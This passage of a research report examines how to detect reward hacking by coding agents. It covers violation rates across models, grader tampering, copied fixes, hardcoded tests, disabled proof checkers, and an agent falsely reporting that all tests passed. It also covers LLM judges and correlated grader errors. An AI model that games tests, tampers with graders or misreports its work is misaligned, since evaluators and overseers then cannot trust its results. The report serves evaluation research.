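The harsher annotator called 38 of the 39 passes unearned, and the more lenient one called 33 unearned. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 83% of the time, since (38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) = 0.83. The annotators agreed 87% of the time, which is a quarter of the way from 83% to perfect agreement, so kappa is about 0.25. When one label is this common, a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low.

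The third label splits the large unearned group in two, which lowers chance agreement to about 55%. Kappa therefore rises even though the annotators agreed less often. An adjusted version of kappa, which treats the labels as equally common, is 0.74 for two labels and 0.69 for three.

The low kappa is therefore less worrying than it looks, but the table shows a different weakness. The judging process matched the annotators on all 31 trajectories where they agreed on one of the three labels. Only one of those 31 was a legitimate pass, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about how often the process wrongly flags legitimate passes. It also leaves out the eight trajectories that people found hardest. Even for the clear cases, 31 out of 31 is consistent with an accuracy as low as about 89%.

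### Violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro

Luo and colleagues applied this process to 3,810 passes on five benchmarks. The largest changes between models were on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15% to 38% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60% to 84% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4% to 25% |
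| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59% to 76% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

Luo and colleagues warn against concluding from this rise and fall that the problem was solved. They do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because a change in the environment could have caused some of it. The runs came from existing evaluations, and nobody had made sure that every model had the same access to the version history and the internet. Most of the fall came from one kind of exploit, the use of reference solutions and similar protected answers. Across the five benchmarks, such cases dropped from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra, and from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1.

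Task selection also affects the rates, because they cover only tasks that a model passed. If a model stops copying a fix and can't write its own, it fails the task, and the task no longer counts toward its rate. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the fall from 73% to 11%.

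The difference in the number of attempts has the opposite effect on the earlier increase from 24%, which would probably have been larger if both models had had the same number. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a single violation among the passing attempts was enough to mark a task.

GPT-5.1 Codex's 2% also depends heavily on the definition. The judges labelled another 28% of its passes unearned but didn't find enough evidence of a violation. Counting all unearned passes would raise its rate to 30%, compared with 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

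### Weighing the evidence in a trajectory

An agent's actions are usually the best evidence of deliberate exploitation, particularly when their order shows what the agent was trying to achieve. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to plan the movements of a simulated two-legged robot. The program it submitted altered the robot's physical description during grading, so that the robot weighed almost nothing and nearly any movement would work. The tampering was not accidental, because in a later revision the agent fixed a file path so that the program could find that description when the grader ran it.

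The agent's stated reasoning is the most direct evidence of what it knew. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) includes traces in which models acknowledge the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate ways to play, and then cheat. Such a trace is strong evidence that the agent cheated knowingly. An agent may not write down everything that influences it, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence of innocence. Desai and colleagues cite research in which inspecting a model's reasoning caught hacks that outcome checks had missed, but became less reliable once training optimised against the inspection.

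The grader's source code helps show whether an action could have affected the grade. In a theorem-proving task that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent tried to edit some saved build files, then gave up, and the edit never reached the grader. It also switched off part of the proof checker in the file it submitted, which produced the pass. Someone who read only the transcript might well have blamed the wrong action. Attempts that can't affect the grade are common. Some exploit attempts in the *BenchShield* collection fitted none of the categories for what had made them possible, and roughly half of the notes on these describe an agent relying on something in its workspace that the grader ignored. Such an attempt may be deliberate, but it can't explain a pass.

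An agent's report to the user is most useful as evidence of intent when it contradicts what the agent had just seen. In a run that Luo and colleagues classify as a violation, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 saw a test fail because of its own change. It then noticed that the tests passed if Python loaded an older, installed copy of the software. It decided that this was good enough and reported "All tests pass," although it knew that those tests had not run the new code.

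An agent that discloses a shortcut or a failing test is much less likely to have intended to deceive, but it may still have taken a shortcut deliberately. In another Opus 4.5 run, an existing test contradicted the instructions. The agent followed the instructions and disclosed that one test still failed. The first judge called the pass unearned, the second called it legitimate, and the final label was unearned but not a violation.

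### How well models judge trajectories

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise reward hacking from the trajectory alone. They gave it the task description, everything the agent had seen and done, and the reward. It did not get the evaluation system's own records, which show what reached the grader and where the reward came from. Over three trials, its average accuracy was 36.4%. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacked runs and accused 62.5% of the honest ones. (These percentages fit a sample of 40 hacked and 40 honest runs.)

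That is worse than the roughly 50% a judge would score by guessing, so something in the transcripts must have misled the judge. One likely reason is the choice of tasks. For their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues picked tasks where a verdict needs evidence recorded during the run, and if the transcript test used the same tasks, it was bound to be hard. Their definition of a violation may also have contributed, since it includes forbidden attempts that earn no reward.

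With the evaluation system's records, *BenchShield* was right in 96% of the cases it decided. The transcript judge's accuracy comes from a different sample, so the difference between the two figures is not a clean measure of what the records add. *BenchShield*'s sample had 144 runs, including 34 that simply executed the task's reference solution. *BenchShield* gave no verdict on 18 of the 144. Counting those as errors lowers its accuracy to 84%, still far better than the transcript judge's. It cleared none of the deliberate exploits, but it wrongly flagged as exploits three of the 50 honest runs on tasks that contained an opening for one.

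Model judges have also done poorly on trajectories written to be difficult. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write synthetic conversations between users and coding agents, with subtle hacks and honest runs that were hard to recognise as honest. After three software engineers checked the results, 517 trajectories remained, 249 of them honest. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it was given one trajectory at a time. (F1 falls both when a judge misses hacks and when it flags honest runs.) Its score rose to 63% when it could compare several trajectories. Judges did better when more of the trajectories in the group were honest, which suggests that showing a suspicious run next to some ordinary ones helps.

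These results look inconsistent beside GPT-5's near-perfect record as a judge in *EvilGenie*. Much of the difference comes from what each judge saw and how visible the exploit was in it:

| Study | What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | The problem and the final code | Almost no errors on unambiguous problems |
| Luo and colleagues | Trajectory, automatic flags, grader's output and submission | Matched people on all 31 agreed cases |
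| Deshpande and colleagues | One synthetic trajectory | F1 score of 45% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Several synthetic trajectories together | F1 score of 63% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Task, trajectory and reward | 36.4% accuracy |
| Zheng and colleagues | Records from the evaluation system as well | 96% accuracy on decided cases |

A competent reader can find a hardcoded answer in the final code, and can detect a copied fix by comparing the agent's commands with its submission. But even a perfect reader of the transcript may have to guess whether a file the agent altered ever reached the grader. Before trusting a model judge's verdicts, an evaluator should therefore test it on the same kind of exploit it will assess, with the same evidence it will have.

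### Tasks where a pass proves a shortcut

Researchers can avoid much of this investigation by designing the task so that honest work cannot produce the suspicious result. ImpossibleBench changes the tests of existing programming problems so that they conflict with the instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so researchers can tell from any pass, without judging the trajectory, that the agent departed from the instructions. It either wrote code to suit the tests or edited the tests.

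Passing a task whose tests conflict with its instructions is not quite proof of bad faith, because an agent that notices the conflict might honestly conclude that the tests are right and the instructions are out of date. That explanation is plausible if the agent changes the behaviour consistently, but much less plausible if it adds an exception for the exact input in one test.

Roth and colleagues plant the shortcut instead. Their agents play text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, with access to a simulated file system that may contain the answer, the game's source code with a deliberate bug, or an opponent's private instructions. The software flags any agent that reads the planted answer or uses the bug. The flagged action is the proof of exploitation, whether or not the agent wins.

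Across 12 models and 21 games, agents triggered a planted shortcut in 17.2% of trajectories on average. In separate experiments with five of the models, most cheated more as the games got harder. Forbidding hacks reduced the rate for all five but did not eliminate it, and threatening the model with replacement made little difference. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

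Roth and colleagues take this repetition, along with the reasoning traces, as a sign that the cheating is deliberate. The repetition is unlikely to be chance, but an agent that believed it was allowed to read the file would also read it every time, and the standard Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files. Cheating after an explicit prohibition is better evidence that the agent is doing it deliberately. The planted bugs are even harder to interpret, because a weak player could trigger one by making an illegal move. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

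Controlled tasks measure how often a model takes a particular kind of shortcut when one is available. To use that rate to interpret a pass on a real task that became a fail on re-grading, an evaluator would also need to know how often real tasks offer such a shortcut and how often honest work fails the stricter grader.

Suppose a model takes 30% of the shortcuts it encounters, honest errors cause 70 dropped passes in 1,000 attempts, and the stricter grader catches every exploit. If 100 of the attempts offer a shortcut, the model exploits 30, which brings the dropped passes to 100 and makes 30% of them exploits. If only 10 attempts offer a shortcut, 3 of the 73 dropped passes (4%) are exploits, even though the model's tendency to take shortcuts is the same. Someone still has to read the trajectories to identify which dropped passes are exploits.

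### From one exploit to a lasting aim

If a reviewer reads a trajectory and finds a clear mechanism, an admission in the agent's reasoning and a direct effect on the grade, then the agent knowingly exploited that task. Wanting to pass this test in this environment is enough to explain the exploit, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model has a hidden aim that it carries from task to task, such as obtaining reward by any means.

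If a single lasting aim caused the exploitation, a model should exploit fairly consistently wherever a shortcut is available, but models often don't. Roth and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of trajectories but looked up hidden answers in only 10%. They conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict what it will do in another. Luo and colleagues found that Fable 5 committed violations on 73% of the matched SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 10% of the tasks in a test-writing benchmark, and none of 295 online-tool tasks. These benchmarks offer different opportunities for exploitation, so the comparison can't rule out a general aim that a model acts on only when exploitation is easy. Still, the variation makes one confirmed exploit poor evidence for such an aim.

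Stronger evidence would have to come from outside the original task. A reviewer could look for the same behaviour in unrelated environments, after clear instructions not to do it, and in cases where it brings no reward.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides evidence that a model which learns to exploit its training tasks can become misaligned more broadly. This requires the exploitation to earn reward during reinforcement learning, so an exploit in a benchmark run has no such effect unless someone later trains on that run. A developer who confirms a deliberate exploit should therefore first check whether the grader that accepted it also supplies rewards in training.

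## An audit of 2,821 passes lost under stricter tests

A developer whose training grader accepts bad work needs to know what kind of work it rewarded and whether training made the problem worse. Zhang investigates both questions in a July 2026 preprint on MBPP, the set of short Python problems. Zhang judged every pass lost under the stricter tests, not just a sample. The models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and each task asks for one short program, so the study is more useful as an example of method than as a guide to how a current coding agent would behave.

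Zhang trained each model in two ways on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of compute. Some runs earned reward by passing the original MBPP tests, and the others by passing the extra tests from MBPP+, a larger set. Each kind had five runs of 400 training steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang later repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

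In the Qwen runs that used the original tests, 2,821 programs earned a reward but failed the extra tests. Zhang calls them all false positives. In this report's terms they are dropped passes, and the audit examines how many were also false passes.

### How correct programs fail the extra tests

MBPP+ comes from EvalPlus, a project that generates tests automatically. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes how this was done for HumanEval. ChatGPT writes some starting inputs, and software makes many variations of them. The software then runs the reference solution on each input and treats its output as the correct answer. Each task also has a contract, a set of conditions that valid inputs must meet, such as *n* > 0, and the software discards inputs that break it.

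This method produced the eighty-fold expansion of HumanEval. However, any bug in the reference solution produces a wrong expected answer, and its quirks become requirements. Liu and colleagues found errors in HumanEval's reference solutions.

Zhang therefore labelled a dropped pass as genuinely wrong code only if none of four other causes explained the failure:

- Faulty extra tests: the expected answer is wrong, so correct code fails.
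- Inputs outside the contract: the test uses an input that the task rules out.
- Differing conventions: the reference follows one defensible reading of the task and the program follows another.
- Resource limits: the program gives the right answer but takes too long on a very large input.

Task 806 has faulty extra tests. The program must find the longest run of capital letters in a string, so the answer for "Aaa" is 1. The reference solution should keep the longest run so far, but it overwrites that value at each lower-case letter. At the first "a" it stores 1, and at the second it stores 0, which it returns. Because of this bug, 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. Zhang excused the programs that failed only those tests. Five others also failed tests with correct expected answers and stayed in the "genuinely wrong" group.

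In task 267, the contract requires an integer input, but three of the extra tests use floating-point numbers such as 1000000.0. Python treats the two types differently, so a program written for integers crashes. The reference solution runs only because its formula works on either type. Faulty tests caused all 97 dropped passes on this task.

Task 639 is to remove names that begin with a lower-case letter. The reference also removes any name with a capital after the first letter, such as "McKay", although the instructions don't include this rule. A program that follows the instructions fails 38 of the 111 extra tests. Zhang excused all 73 dropped passes.

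Task 771 shows why an auditor has to check which tests a program failed. The program must decide whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one extra test uses an empty expression, which the instructions don't cover. Of the 81 dropped passes, 60 failed only that test, and Zhang excused them. The other 21 also failed on ordinary expressions, so they counted as wrong. A reviewer who expects any program to handle empty input might have ruled differently on some of the 60.

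### From 69% wrong to 48%

Zhang first ran two small pilot audits, and both failed. The first was a blind manual check of 24 dropped passes. Eight of the verdicts depended on faults in the tests. The scoring software agreed with EvalPlus's own software on all 24, so it was not the cause. The second pilot re-examined 20 programs already labelled as genuinely wrong and overturned six of the labels. Zhang admits that this pilot had only about a 1% chance of meeting its pass mark, which could have been calculated from the numbers in its plan.

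The overturned labels came from only five tasks with unusually many dropped passes, so 6 in 20 is not a general error rate. But the pilots did show that the labels were not yet reliable enough for a sample to settle the question. Zhang responded by judging the entire pool under written rules for each task, and then revised those rules several times as more faults came to light. The number of programs that counted as wrong fell with the revisions (the first two counts are inferred from the published percentages):

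| Stage of the audit | Genuinely wrong | Share of 2,821 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of rules | 1,942 | 68.84% |
| Later revision | 1,690 | 59.91% |
| Final rules | 1,342 | 47.57% |

The programs and test results were the same throughout. Zhang eventually excused 600 programs, or 31% of those first labelled as wrong.

Zhang decided in advance that a revision could only excuse programs, never add to the wrong ones. This prevents an auditor from adjusting the rules until the result looks dramatic. It also means a program excused by mistake stays excused, so the final share could be too low. But it could just as easily be too high, because the last fall (12 points) was larger than the one before it (9 points), and another round might have found more faults. One person made all the rulings and language models did much of the analysis, so it is unclear how often a second person would have disagreed.

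The 95% interval for the final share runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. Zhang calculated it by resampling whole tasks, because the dropped passes cluster by task. If the 2,821 programs were independent, the interval would run only from about 45.7% to 49.4%. The wider interval implies that they provide about as much information as 66 independent programs.

Because of the same clustering, the result depends heavily on how the auditor averages it. If each task counts equally, 81% of the dropped passes are wrong, because a large share of the excused programs come from a few tasks with faulty tests, while on a typical task most of the dropped passes contain real bugs. An auditor who picked one program at random from each task would therefore expect to find about 81% wrong. Covering many tasks is still sensible, but to estimate how much of the gap is wrong code, the auditor has to weight each task by its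 number of dropped passes.

#### What a naive count would have claimed

Zhang also reports the result without excusing faults in the tests or the tasks. On that count, 2,694 of the Qwen programs were wrong, or 95% of the dropped passes. Someone who stopped there would have reported about twice as much wrong code as the audit confirmed. The other two models show the same problem:

| Model | Dropped passes | Naive count of wrong code | Confirmed by audit | Confirmed share |
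|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2,821 | 2,694 | 1,342 | 47.57% |
| DeepSeek | 2,151 | 2,046 | 976 | 45.37% |
| Llama | 2,176 | 2,082 | 1,366 | 62.78% |

The replications support the claim that a large share of the dropped passes were genuinely wrong, but they don't support any particular figure for that share. Their published intervals are narrow (43.2% to 47.5% for DeepSeek and 61.8% to 63.8% for Llama), but they reflect only the variation between training runs and ignore the clustering by task that made the Qwen interval so wide.

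Llama's higher share doesn't show that it wrote worse code. Zhang examined its programs least thoroughly, and 9.3% of its failures contained code that wasn't valid Python after extraction. The Qwen figure also stood at about 60% before its last revision, so more auditing might well lower Llama's.

#### Whether a model could do the audit

Zhang tested whether larger models could recognise the wrong programs by reading the code without running it. Each model was scored by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.6 scored 0.96 on both the DeepSeek and Llama programs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 and 0.89. GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed part of the project's files, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is safer to rely on. A developer could use such a model to decide which dropped passes to read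 first.

The judges did much worse on programs written by large models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on its own programs, and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.64 on its own. Each scored about 0.59 on the other's programs, so favouritism is not an obvious explanation. The labels may be part of the problem, because in this experiment they appear to come directly from the test results, without Zhang's rulings. A judge could therefore be marked wrong for approving a correct program that a faulty test had failed.

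### Percentages with different denominators

The preprint contains several false-pass percentages that sound alike. For the Qwen model, they are:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 15.30% | Programs that failed the extra tests, before training | Programs that passed the original tests |
| 14.5% to 15.2% | Programs that failed the extra tests, during training | Rewarded programs |
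| 8.82% | Programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests | All programs written during training |

The preprint describes the 8.82% as a share of rewarded programs in one place and of all programs in another, but only the second description fits its other numbers. The published pass rates and counts imply that the five Qwen runs produced 32,000 programs, and 2,821 is 8.82% of 32,000. About 18,800 programs earned a reward, and 2,821 is 15% of those.

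If a strict pass requires passing both sets of tests, these totals give a gap of 8.8 percentage points. The 1,342 genuinely wrong programs account for 4.2 of those points, slightly less than half, and the four other causes account for the remaining 4.6.

(The condition about both sets matters because the extra tests mostly do not include the original ones. In the runs trained on the extra tests, 1.25% of rewarded programs across the three models failed the original tests.)

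#### The conditioning trap

Zhang warns about an especially misleading comparison between two pass rates, which have different denominators. About 82% of the Qwen programs that passed the original tests also passed the extra tests. (The totals above imply 85%, so Zhang probably averaged the figure in some other way.) In the runs trained on the extra tests, 50.4% of all programs passed those tests. Comparing the two rates directly makes it look as if training on the weaker tests produced a far better model.

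The 82% leaves out every program that failed the original tests, which is about 41% of everything the model wrote. Those programs are mostly bad, so removing them makes what remains look good. The 50.4% includes all programs, good and bad. When both figures cover everything the model wrote, the apparent advantage disappears:

| Runs | Programs that passed the stricter check | Out of |
|---|---|---|
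| Trained on the original tests | About 82% | Programs that passed the original tests |
| Trained on the original tests | 50.0% | All programs |
| Trained on the extra tests | 50.4% | All programs |

Even the last two rows use slightly different checks. The 50.0% is the share that passed both sets of tests, while the 50.4% is the share that passed the extra tests, whether or not they passed the original ones. That difference alone could explain the remaining 0.4 points.

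The 82% validly estimates only how likely a program is to pass the extra tests if it has passed the original ones. Using it to compare models or training methods is misleading, and the same mistake can occur whenever an evaluator re-grades only the passes.

### Whether training taught the errors

The runs trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward (58.8% against 50.4%). Unlike the 8.8-point gap, this difference compares two sets of programs, each scored by the tests used in its own training.

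If the additional reward had come from better programming, the advantage should also have appeared on new tasks. Zhang tested the trained models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 from HumanEval+, and graded both kinds of run with the extra tests. The Qwen models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests. Training on the original tests had inflated the reward without measurably improving the models' ability or doing much measurable damage to it.

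Zhang had decided beforehand to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as harmless. The upper bound on the estimated loss was 0.75 points, well within that limit. But the limit was generous, because training improved the Qwen models by only about 2 points on these new tasks, whichever tests they used. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement. Zhang also acknowledges that the experiment could not reliably detect true differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

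An average can also hide damage on particular tasks. On the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests had accepted bad programs, Qwen did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and DeepSeek's result was in the opposite direction. The result is weak evidence of harm, though it would be worth testing in another experiment.

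#### Why the errors look like old ones

A model that was learning to exploit the original tests should have produced more dropped passes as training went on. Qwen's dropped passes made up 14.5% of its rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. Llama's share was flat, and DeepSeek's fell slightly. Zhang repeated the analysis with only the genuinely wrong programs and again found no growth. The largest increase compatible with the data was about one percentage point over the whole run, compared with a level of about 7%.

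The models could have learned bad habits from the reward. Each training group held eight programs for the same task. If a group contained both a correct pass and a wrong one, they earned the same reward, so training did not favour the wrong one. But in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with any passes, every pass was a dropped pass, so training pushed the model only towards programs that failed the extra tests. This share did not grow over time.

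Zhang then checked whether the models already made these errors before training. The check covered 11 tasks on which the same failing output kept recurring. The three untrained models wrote new programs for these tasks, and Zhang kept only those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11 tasks, the recurring output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' dropped passes. Two other ways of averaging the models give seven and ten tasks instead of nine.

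A comparison with the trained models' dropped passes must include only untrained programs that also passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. On task 771, every program in both groups gave the recurring output, so training is not needed to explain it. Only 60% of all the untrained models' programs gave that output, so comparing against all of them would make selection by the original tests look like an effect of training.

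This control is less informative about genuine bugs than the nine out of 11 suggests. In five of the 11 tasks (267, 639, 771, 781 and 806), Zhang had excused most or all of the Qwen model's dropped passes. The recurring "wrong" output on those tasks is often a correct answer or a reasonable interpretation, so it's unsurprising that an untrained model can produce it. The untrained models matched the trained ones on five of the other six tasks, which still supports Zhang's explanation, but with a smaller sample.

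A separate check made before training supports the same conclusion. Zhang took 16 programs per task from each model and measured what fraction of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. For Qwen, this fraction strongly predicted where dropped passes would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfectly matching order. On tasks where the early check had found a problem, 45.9% of rewarded programs were dropped passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Dropped passes therefore appeared mostly where they had already been common. Faulty extra tests would also produce this pattern, since they fail correct programs both before and after training.

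Zhang also searched the dropped passes from all three models for signs of cheating and found none. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different, so the models were not repeating a single trick. Zhang sometimes writes that the reward "exploits" weak tests, meaning only that wrong programs received reward, and nothing in the study meets the standard for deliberate exploitation.

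The simplest explanation for these results is selection. The models already made certain mistakes, and the original tests missed some of them, so programs with those mistakes earned rewards along with the correct ones. Training did not noticeably teach the models to make new mistakes or to look for gaps in the tests.

### Larger models and longer training

Because 400 steps may be too few, Zhang also ran DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps, with three new runs of each kind, and found no growth in the share of groups in which every pass was a dropped pass. The experiment was sensitive enough to make this result fairly convincing for DeepSeek, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. Both models trained on the same 250 tasks as before, so the longer runs do not show what would happen with different tasks.

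If a model passes more often while dropped passes stay at 15% of its rewards, it produces more bad programs even though their share is flat. In the longer Llama runs, one estimate found that dropped passes became more common among all programs, mostly early in training. Zhang attributes this to the rising overall pass rate. Whether the problem appears to be growing can therefore depend on whether dropped passes are measured as a share of rewards or of all programs.

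Model size is a more serious limit. A model can only learn an exploit if it sometimes produces that exploit by chance and gets rewarded. Zhang's experiment showed only that these small models did not exploit the tests within 800 steps, so Gupta and Joshi overstate the result when they list it among errors that a model cannot exploit. A stronger model might find a shortcut that the small models never tried.

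Other graders have had much worse effects. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, training against a language-model grader that readily rewarded reasoning phrases led to 94% of outputs consisting of the words "Thought Process:". In another, models had to infer a logical rule from examples, but the grader checked only their answers, so they learned to list the answers individually. From about step 250, the reward rose without a matching improvement in the real task. In a third, models could overwrite the tests, and two of eight learned to do so without first seeing examples of cheating.

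Zhang's models had fewer opportunities of this kind because they wrote one short program at a time and, unlike a coding agent, had no project to explore. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measured how grader errors affect the training of coding agents, and the models in the studies they reviewed rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

Weak tests do occur in training data for larger agents. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 trajectories used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding agent and found that 19.4% had passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the task. It is an open question whether such an agent would only keep its existing errors, as Zhang's models did, or learn to look for new ones.

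Developers can check this for their own models fairly easily. Before training, they can collect several attempts at each task and run both graders on them, then repeat this at intervals during training and compare the results over all attempts. A rising rate of dropped passes, or a kind of failure that the model never produced before training, would be a reason to suspect that the model is learning to exploit the grader. Developers would still need to examine the failures themselves, because Zhang's first set of labels would have overstated the amount of wrong code by almost half.

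## Why a gap of zero does not rule out shortcuts

A trajectory affects the gap only when the two graders disagree about it, so a shortcut that satisfies both graders, or neither, does not change the gap. A developer who re-grades a set of trajectories and finds a gap of zero therefore knows only that the two pass rates match. The agent may have done the work as intended, but at least five other explanations are possible.

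### Copied answers that are correct

An agent can find the right answer somewhere and submit a copy of it. If the copy is accurate, it will pass any number of fair tests of the output.

Such copying was common in Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 Max, in which a model reviewed 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's version history. Re-grading those runs with more tests would probably have shown little or no gap.

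The agent sometimes went looking for an answer after only a small hint that one existed. In one task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the command-line tool jq but failed because the installed copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution. Jain also notes that attempts became more frequent when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping, so these percentages depend on the prompt as well as the model.

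### Heuristics that both suites miss

A program can also be wrong in a way that neither suite tests. In EvilGenie, where the hidden tests were a random portion of each problem's original tests, three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every visible and hidden test. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor distribution of test cases.

A gap of zero doesn't rule out shortcuts, partly because the hidden tests are a random portion of the original suite. If the suite contains no input that breaks a heuristic, the hidden tests can't contain one either. Holding back tests therefore catches programs that memorised the visible cases, but not those that happen to pass the whole suite.

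These are Claude Code's submissions to the 145 unambiguous problems that passed the visible tests, with counts reconstructed from the published percentages:

| Human verdict | Passed visible and hidden tests | Passed only visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Reward hacking | 0 | 1 |

The hidden tests caught only three of the six heuristics. Claude Code's gap was 4.1 percentage points, and it would have been 6.2 if the tests had caught the other three.

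Hardcoded answers can also pass the hidden tests. On the nine ambiguous problems, three of the nine hardcoded submissions passed, one from each agent. One plausible reason is that the special cases covered only a few awkward inputs and ordinary code handled the rest.

### Blind spots that two graders share

Suppose the original grader passes 20% of wrong submissions and the stricter grader passes 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of wrong submissions pass both graders. If every wrong submission that passes the stricter grader also passes the original one, 10% pass both.

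Complete overlap is not unusual, since it occurs whenever the stricter suite keeps all the original tests and adds new ones. Passing both suites is then no stronger evidence against shortcuts than passing the stricter suite alone.

The gap does not depend on the overlap at all. This table assumes 1,000 submissions, of which 400 are wrong, and graders that never fail correct work:

| False-pass rates (original, stricter) | Overlap | Wrong work only the original passes | Wrong work only the stricter passes | Wrong work both pass | Gap |
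|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | By chance only | 72 | 32 | 8 | 4 points |
| 20%, 10% | Complete | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4 points |
| 20%, 20% | By chance only | 64 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| 20%, 20% | Complete | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the graders agree on every trajectory and 80 wrong submissions earn full reward from both.

#### Independent authors make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem earlier with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the majority's output counts as correct. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by comparing 27 versions that programmers had written independently.

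All the programmers, at two universities, worked from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable by itself, but that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-systems engineers, says each version went through one million automated tests. He also quotes the original conclusion, which rejects the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level, for "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment".

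Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A result from one problem can't be used to predict how much two other programs' errors will overlap, but it does show that separate authorship is not enough to justify multiplying two error rates.

Graders' errors can overlap even if the graders have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the wrong submissions have obvious faults that every grader catches, and the other half have subtle faults that each of two graders independently misses 20% of the time. Each grader then misses 10% of wrong submissions overall. Both graders miss 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of them, twice the 1% given by multiplying the overall rates (0.1 × 0.1).

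#### Language models used as judges

Language models' errors overlap more than this, perhaps partly because developers train the models in similar ways. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of pairs of judges, so its panel of nine was worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly gave the label "contradiction".

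In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models they tested, even when the models came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Replacing both graders with more accurate models may therefore reduce each grader's errors but make the remaining errors overlap more.

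The correlation φ between two graders' false passes gives the share of wrong work that both accept:

$$P(\text{both pass}) = a_1a_2 + \varphi\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)}$$

If two graders have false-pass rates of 20% and 10%, the chance that both wrongly pass the same work is 2% plus 12% times φ, the correlation between their false passes. A correlation of 0.21 gives 4.5%, and 0.39 gives 6.7%. The published correlations are only a rough guide because they cover all the judges' errors, not just false passes of agents' work.

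### Changes that cancel

The gap can also be zero when many verdicts change. Suppose the original grader passes 700 of 1,000 trajectories. The stricter grader fails 60 of those because the agent special-cased the visible tests, and it passes 60 legitimate solutions that the original grader had wrongly failed. Both graders pass 700, so the gap and the statistic in McNemar's test are both zero.

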